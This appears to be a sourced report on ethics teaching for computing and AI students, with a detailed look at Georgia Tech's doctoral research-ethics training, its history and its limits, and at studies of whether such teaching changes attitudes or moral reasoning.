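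One finding supports Howard's advice to use real cases. A dilemma given to students resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an emissions test. Of the 19 students who later mentioned the scandal, none had been willing to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 had. But the students who knew about the scandal may already have been more interested in ethics. It would be easy to test whether knowing about it makes a difference by teaching the case to a random half of a class.

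Surveys at Georgia Tech give reasons to want better teaching, but they don't show what works. *Social responsibility attitudes among undergraduate computer science students* (Kreth, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2022) analysed responses from 982 students at or near graduation, 184 of them in computing. On a seven-point scale of how far students felt obliged to use their professional skills to help others, computing students averaged 4.84, compared with 5.28 for the whole sample. Engineering and science students also scored higher than computing students after the researchers accounted for gender, ethnicity and whether students' parents had been to college.

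The analysis included only 8.9% of the invited students. They were surveyed once, so the results can't show whether computing degrees weaken these attitudes or attract people whose attitudes are already weaker. Kreth and colleagues also didn't compare the ethics teaching in different degree programs.

In a related study, *The impact of community engagement on undergraduate social responsibility attitudes*, Schiff, Lee and colleagues (2023) surveyed the same 128 students before college and again after two years. The students' average social responsibility score barely changed, from 5.99 to 5.95 out of 7, and they came to care more about salary relative to helping people when thinking about jobs. Students who did more community work, such as volunteering, tended to gain more in social responsibility. But they chose to do it, so this is weak evidence that requiring such work would have the same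 effect.

None of these studies observed anyone at work. A questionnaire measures only intentions or attitudes, and it leaves out the deadlines and managers that mattered so much at Boeing. In a review of the field in *Social Responsibility and Ethics in STEM Education*, Kreth, Schiff and colleagues (2024) call for more research on how students' attitudes affect professional practice. Hillis and colleagues published the plan for their review of research on AI ethics teaching before they had finished the review. The plan lists the idea that such teaching leads to better outcomes as an assumption to explore.

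Researchers could learn something about behaviour without following graduates for years. They could randomly choose which sections of a course get ethics lessons, then give every student the same programming task a year later without mentioning ethics. They would count how many students check whether their model makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. This wouldn't show how students would act under pressure from a manager, but it would be better evidence of behaviour than another survey.

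### Lessons inside technical courses or a separate course

The main argument for embedding ethics in technical courses is that students need to practise it while doing technical work. Grosz and colleagues noticed that even students who cared about ethics quickly forgot about it once absorbed in a design task. They think sessions in many courses would reinforce each other, though they don't expect one session to produce an ethical designer. Teaching ethics in a separate course may also lead students to think it is a separate job, which is the attitude Borenstein and Howard want to change.

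A separate course gives students time to study ethics in more depth, and the department needs only one qualified teacher or team. In the survey by Barkhuff and colleagues, 86% of those who mainly taught separate ethics courses covered ethical theories, compared with 52% of those who mainly taught ethics within other courses. This difference matters only if theories are useful, and teachers ranked knowledge of them as the least important of six learning goals. But the extra time is useful for more than theory, because students can calculate a disparate impact ratio in an hour but probably need longer to argue properly about what it leaves out.

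In *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*, Ferdman and Ratti (2024) complain that embedded lessons rarely specify what students should learn, and that they mix up questions about an engineer's own conduct with questions for society as a whole. In the bus role-play, for example, an engineer can decide to report a faulty sensor, but whether the city should replace its drivers is a political decision. Separate courses may be no clearer about what students should learn. Hillis and colleagues cite an analysis of 503 AI ethics syllabuses from 66 universities in which about 85% had poorly stated learning outcomes.

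In Barkhuff and colleagues' survey, 57% of teachers favoured a separate course plus lessons throughout the curriculum, 25% wanted only embedded lessons and 14% wanted only a separate course. The sample probably leaned towards people who already valued ethics teaching, and their preferences aren't evidence of what students learn. Without a good trial comparing the formats, using both seems a reasonable choice for a department with the resources. A department without them should probably choose according to its staff, since a well-taught separate course is likely to work better than embedded lessons from many reluctant lecturers.

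### The missing lesson on overtrust

None of the three proposals mentions overtrust, although the paper lists it as a problem. Participatory design might reveal some of it, and FEAT's transparency might help users see a system's limits. But a team could satisfy every fairness test and still release a product that people rely on too much. In Barkhuff and colleagues' survey of teachers, bias was the most commonly covered ethics topic, at 70%, and overtrust was not among the top five.

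A lesson on overtrust would have to teach students to study users as well as the model. Students would need to find out where the system fails, including in uses its developers didn't intend, and then watch what people do when it gives a wrong answer. Asking users whether they trust it wouldn't be enough, because people in the evacuation experiments often misreported their actions.

Students would also have to measure how often users reject good advice, the opposite of overtrust. Suppose software classifies 100 scans as healthy or diseased and gets 10 wrong. Users who always follow it make 10 errors. The developers then add a warning, and users correct 6 of the 10 mistakes but wrongly overrule 9 of the 90 correct answers. They now make 4 + 9 = 13 errors. The warning has reduced overtrust but increased the total number of errors, which makes the results worse if all errors are equally bad.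 It may still be worth adding if missing a disease is much worse than a false alarm.

Finally, students should redesign the system and test it again. They might make it mark its results as uncertain only for the kinds of scan it often gets wrong, or reject children's scans if its developers tested it only on adults.

Some teachers already cover parts of this. Wang and Yi's scheme for analysing students' answers includes overdependence on automation as a threat to human autonomy. At San Francisco State University, according to the education news site Higher Ed Dive, students who develop a medical application have to discuss how its errors would affect patients. Their teacher also wants them to ask whether a human could shut the application down in an emergency.

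### How far universities had got by 2026

Official guidance has moved towards what Borenstein and Howard wanted. The 2023 US computer science curriculum guidelines, which the ACM wrote with two other professional societies, added topics on society, ethics and professionalism to every substantive area. But the guidelines are recommendations, and departments decide what to teach. Judith Uchidiuno, one of Barkhuff's co-authors, said in a Georgia Tech article that guest lectures are easy to arrange, but that lasting collaboration with other departments requires computer science departments to recognise that ethics is important.

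Specialist courses have grown faster. Higher Ed Dive describes rising demand for certificates and master's degrees in AI ethics, some for people with little background in computing. It also cites a 2025 study that counted more than 100,000 job postings a year asking for expertise in AI ethics. This is some evidence against the computer science students' view that the job market doesn't reward ethics. But demand for specialists could also encourage other developers to leave ethics to them.

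It is hard to say what share of AI developers now graduate with repeated ethics lessons. In Barkhuff and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents had taught some ethics, but people who teach ethics were more likely to respond. In *The generative AI ethics landscape as seen by Chinese middle school students* (2026), Zhang, Wan and colleagues review the international literature and conclude that AI ethics education is still at an early stage, with little systematic teaching or assessment. They note that courses often include ethics only "if time allows".

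## Research ethics training for graduate students at Georgia Tech

Many American universities already require some of their students to study the responsible conduct of research (RCR), because the agencies that fund their research insist on it. This is ethics training, though not in AI. Borenstein oversaw Georgia Tech's RCR training for more than a decade. Georgia Tech made it compulsory for every new doctoral student, which makes it a useful precedent for the 2021 proposals.

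### Why US funders require it

In RCR training, students learn who deserves to be named as an author, how to look after data and what to do if a colleague seems to be inventing results.

The main argument for teaching research ethics is that students otherwise pick it up from whoever is in the lab. According to the National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017), training in research norms is too often ad hoc. A student whose supervisor adds friends' names to papers may conclude that everyone does it.

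The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, has very different rules from the NSF. Phillips, Nestor and colleagues (2017), in *America COMPETES at 5 years*, report that NIH has required ethics teaching for its training grants since 1990. In 2009 it set a minimum of eight hours of face-to-face teaching and ruled that online courses alone were not enough. The NSF had few formal requirements until 2007, when Congress told it to make universities plan RCR training for the students and postdoctoral researchers on its grants. Since January 2010, a university official has had to certify that such a plan exists. The NSF left the length, format and content of the training to the universities.

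This freedom made the rule hard to enforce. Slides from the Council of Graduate Schools quote a 2017 review by the NSF's Inspector General, whose staff found that some universities' training did little to educate participants. The staff had no basis for calling the training insufficient, however, because the NSF had never defined "appropriate" training.

The U.S. Code's *Responsible conduct of research* (2022) has since extended the NSF training requirement to faculty and other senior staff. Draft NSF rules would add research security, export controls and disclosure, according to FASEB's *Washington Update* (2026). Those three topics mostly concern researchers' duties to the government rather than to the people a new technology will affect.

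### How research ethics differs from AI ethics

Research ethics is about how people carry out a study, while AI ethics is about what a product does to people. A doctoral student could photograph only people who consented, report the error rates honestly, credit every co-author, and still produce software that leads police to the wrong man. A student who made up the accuracy figures for a music recommendation program would commit research misconduct even if the program never hurt anyone.

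Asking whether the people in a data set agreed to be included is part of running a proper study. Some questions concern both the research and the product built from it. Asking who is missing from the data, for example, is part of good research and also helps predict whom the product will work poorly for.

Georgia Tech's own evacuation experiment raised separate questions of research ethics and AI ethics. The first was whether the team could fairly mislead volunteers about the study and then fill a hallway with smoke, and the second was whether anyone should build a robot that people follow so readily. University review boards deal mainly with the treatment of participants, and US regulations tell them not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A project can therefore pass review without anyone asking what the finished technology will do.

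Georgia Tech's RCR program covers eleven topics, of which "science and engineering in society" is the closest to AI ethics. Most of the others, such as peer review, conflicts of interest and the care of laboratory animals, have little to do with it.

### The 2011 policy and its current rules

In 2011, Georgia Tech began requiring all new doctoral students to take training in the responsible conduct of research (RCR), regardless of who funded their research. Borenstein and Butera (2013), in *Implementing a Campus-Wide RCR Training Requirement for Doctoral Students*, called this going "beyond compliance". It makes sense, since fabricating data is equally wrong whether a company or the government funds the work.

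The training has two parts. Georgia Tech's *Responsible Conduct of Research (RCR) Training Requirements Overview for Doctoral Students* (2026) gives the rules as of June 28, 2026:

- **Online course.** Students must finish a course from the CITI Program, an outside provider, within 60 days of enrolling. If they miss the deadline, they can't register for classes until they finish it.
- **Taught course.** Students must also pass PHIL 6000, a one-credit course called Responsible Conduct of Research, or their own program's approved alternative. Georgia Tech prefers them to do so in their first year.

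Students must complete both before they apply for PhD candidacy, the stage at which a university formally admits them to work on a dissertation. The rules have changed little since Borenstein left for the NSF. The main change came in April 2023, when the university shortened the online deadline from 90 days, according to Georgia Tech's *Handbooks, Catalog Links, and Other Information*. Georgia Tech estimated in its *Responsible Conduct of Research (RCR) Academic Policy for Doctoral Students* (2019) that the online course takes about three to five hours.

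A program that wants its own course needs a committee's approval. The course must spend at least eight hours on the RCR topics, the same minimum that NIH sets, and cover all eleven unless the committee agrees to drop some. Computing students take CS 7001, Introduction to Graduate Studies, which has met the requirement since fall 2013, according to Georgia Tech's course list.

Borenstein and Butera wanted programs to do this because teaching materials had traditionally come from biomedical and social research. A case about patient records may not help someone who designs turbines. But the two reported three difficulties:

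- Georgia Tech had to offer enough courses to keep classes small enough for discussion.
- It had to find faculty who knew enough about ethics to teach them.
- It had to persuade programs to develop their own versions, especially in engineering.

They responded to the shortage of teachers with an orientation that introduced faculty to the material. They also began work on an online course for engineers. Borenstein's CV on Georgia Tech's website lists the CITI Program's *RCR for Engineering*, which he edited with Daniel Smith in 2015.

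The third difficulty seems to have lasted. Thirteen programs had an approved alternative by June 2026, but only three of them were in the main engineering fields (biomedical, chemical and civil), and the civil engineering course was on hold. Mechanical, electrical and aerospace engineering were not on the list, so their doctoral students take PHIL 6000.

### How unusual the policy was

Georgia Tech was early but not the first. Duke University had made RCR training a degree requirement for every PhD student by fall 2003, according to Wright's *Institutionalizing Research Ethics and Scholarly Integrity*.

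The best comparison is a survey from the summer of 2011, just before Georgia Tech's rule took effect. For *Do U.S. Research Institutions Meet or Exceed Federal Mandates...?*, Resnik and Dinse (2012) surveyed the 200 best-funded US research institutions, and 144 replied. All 144 had an RCR program, but 69 trained only the people whom federal rules covered.

Of the 144 institutions, 7 said they required training of all doctoral students, and 16 said they required it of all graduate students. If no institution gave both answers, 23 of them, or 16%, had a rule at least as broad as Georgia Tech's. The survey is fifteen years old, so it can't show how common such rules are today.

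### The case against online-only training

In 2008, an NSF-funded workshop at the National Academy of Engineering concluded that online courses without an instructor don't prepare people for the ethical problems they will meet. Such a course can teach the rules on authorship and test students' recall of them, but it gives students little practice in, say, telling a senior professor that he hasn't earned authorship.

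Phillips and colleagues examined the NSF training plans of 91 research-intensive universities in 2015 and found that trainees at 75 of them could satisfy the plan through online training alone. Cost may be part of the reason, since most of these universities probably already had CITI subscriptions. Georgia Tech was one of the 16 where online training alone was not enough for any group of NSF trainees.

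Georgia Tech has doctoral students take the online course to prepare for in-person instruction. But master's students who write a thesis can meet their RCR degree requirement with the online course alone, unless a funder demands more. It is hard to see why online training alone would be enough for them but not for doctoral students doing similar research.

The workshop also warned against teaching ethics only once, and Georgia Tech does less well on this point. Its doctoral policy does not require students to repeat the training later, although some funders do. Likewise, 78 of the 91 plans did not require people to repeat the training.

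Phillips and colleagues compared the plans with expert opinion about good teaching rather than with measurements of what students learned. In-person instruction doesn't guarantee good training either. *Developing, implementing, and transferring a faculty-led RCR training program* (2025) describes NIH's in-person requirement as having become a "check-the-box" exercise at many institutions.

### What PHIL 6000 covers, and where AI comes in

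One section of PHIL 6000 in summer 2026 met twice, on a Tuesday and a Thursday, from 9:30 to 5:15. Buskell's syllabus, *Responsible Conduct of Research*, schedules just under nine hours of teaching, plus time for questions and online discussion. Students must contribute to discussion forums and write a paper of 500 to 600 words on the main ethical issues in their own research. The forums and attendance are worth 65 points out of 100 and the pass mark is 70, so nobody can pass without the paper.

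No scheduled session is about AI. The syllabus mentions AI only in its coursework rules, which concern honest authorship, a part of research ethics. Buskell bans tools such as ChatGPT at every stage, including brainstorming, unless a student gets permission and discloses the use. Students must write the paper in an online document so that he can check how they wrote it.

AI could still come up in the 75-minute session on science and engineering in society, one of the two longest in the course, and a student who works on AI could write the paper about its effects on people. But a student could also complete the course without considering algorithmic bias or overtrust. PHIL 6000 is also not the best guide to what Georgia Tech's AI researchers learn, because doctoral students in computing normally take CS 7001 instead.

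Other universities have begun to connect RCR training with AI, though they too treat it mainly as a research tool. A proposal to the UC Riverside Academic Senate for a campus-wide training requirement cites the responsible use of AI as one reason all trainees need a shared grounding in research conduct.

### A pilot course and a test of moral judgment

Borenstein also worked on a course that was closer in spirit to AI ethics, though its subject was biotechnology. Roberta Berry led the project with NSF funding from 2009 to 2012, and she, Borenstein and Butera described the pilot in 2013. The pilot used problem-based learning, in which students work through an open-ended problem.

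The students came from four US institutions and from fields including engineering, law and medicine. They worked on what the team called "fractious problems", which are new, complicated and morally charged problems that the public can neither avoid nor agree about. Synthetic biology, which can create new forms of life, raises several of them. Students practised looking for historical precedents, predicting how a policy would affect everyone involved and finding limited principles that people with different worldviews could share. They then presented their results to policymakers, experts and members of the public.

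The three concluded that the approach "may provide a model" for educating future bioscientists and bioengineers. The modest wording is appropriate because a pilot can show that a course is feasible without showing that it works better than another. A follow-up, *Navigating Bioethical Waters* (2015), argues that biotechnology professionals have a social responsibility to help resolve the policy problems their work creates. Borenstein and Howard want AI professionals to have a similar mindset.

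Borenstein, Drake and colleagues (2010) developed the Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT) to find out whether ethics classes improve students' reasoning. It measures moral judgment, meaning how people reason about a dilemma they are given. The test is modeled on an older general test, the Defining Issues Test, but uses technical dilemmas from science and engineering.

The researchers gave the test to students before and after their courses and compared the results with those of a control group that had no overt ethics teaching. Students in several separate ethics classes improved significantly more than the control group on a measure that combined multiple stages of moral development, but students in other such classes did not. The researchers did not assign students to classes at random, so those in the successful classes may have been more ready to learn.

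Students who had studied ethics before did not have significantly different starting scores from those who hadn't. The researchers thought this could mean that the effect of teaching doesn't last. This is weak evidence, since the earlier teaching may have been brief or poor. If they are right, it is an argument against any one-time requirement, including Georgia Tech's.

The 2021 paper focuses more on moral sensitivity, for which the team developed a companion test. The Online Ethics Center's *Test of Ethical Sensitivity in Science and Engineering (TESSE)* explains that people read a case and rate how much they agree with a series of statements. The test may overestimate people's sensitivity at work, because anyone taking an ethics test knows to look for ethical issues.

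### What the program shares with the 2021 paper

Georgia Tech requires all doctoral students to take RCR training, lets programs fit it to their discipline, and relies on discussion. Borenstein and Howard apply much the same ideas to AI in their 2021 paper. They don't discuss the RCR program there, so any influence can only be inferred from Borenstein's career. By 2021 he had overseen the policy for nine years, which probably affected what he thought universities could do.

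But in their 2021 paper, Borenstein and Howard call for ethics to recur throughout a technical degree, whereas a doctoral student can finish PHIL 6000 in two days of classes and a few weeks of assignments. Even that small requirement met with a shortage of teachers and reluctance from engineering programs. It also applies only to doctoral students, and many people who build AI systems never enter a doctoral program.
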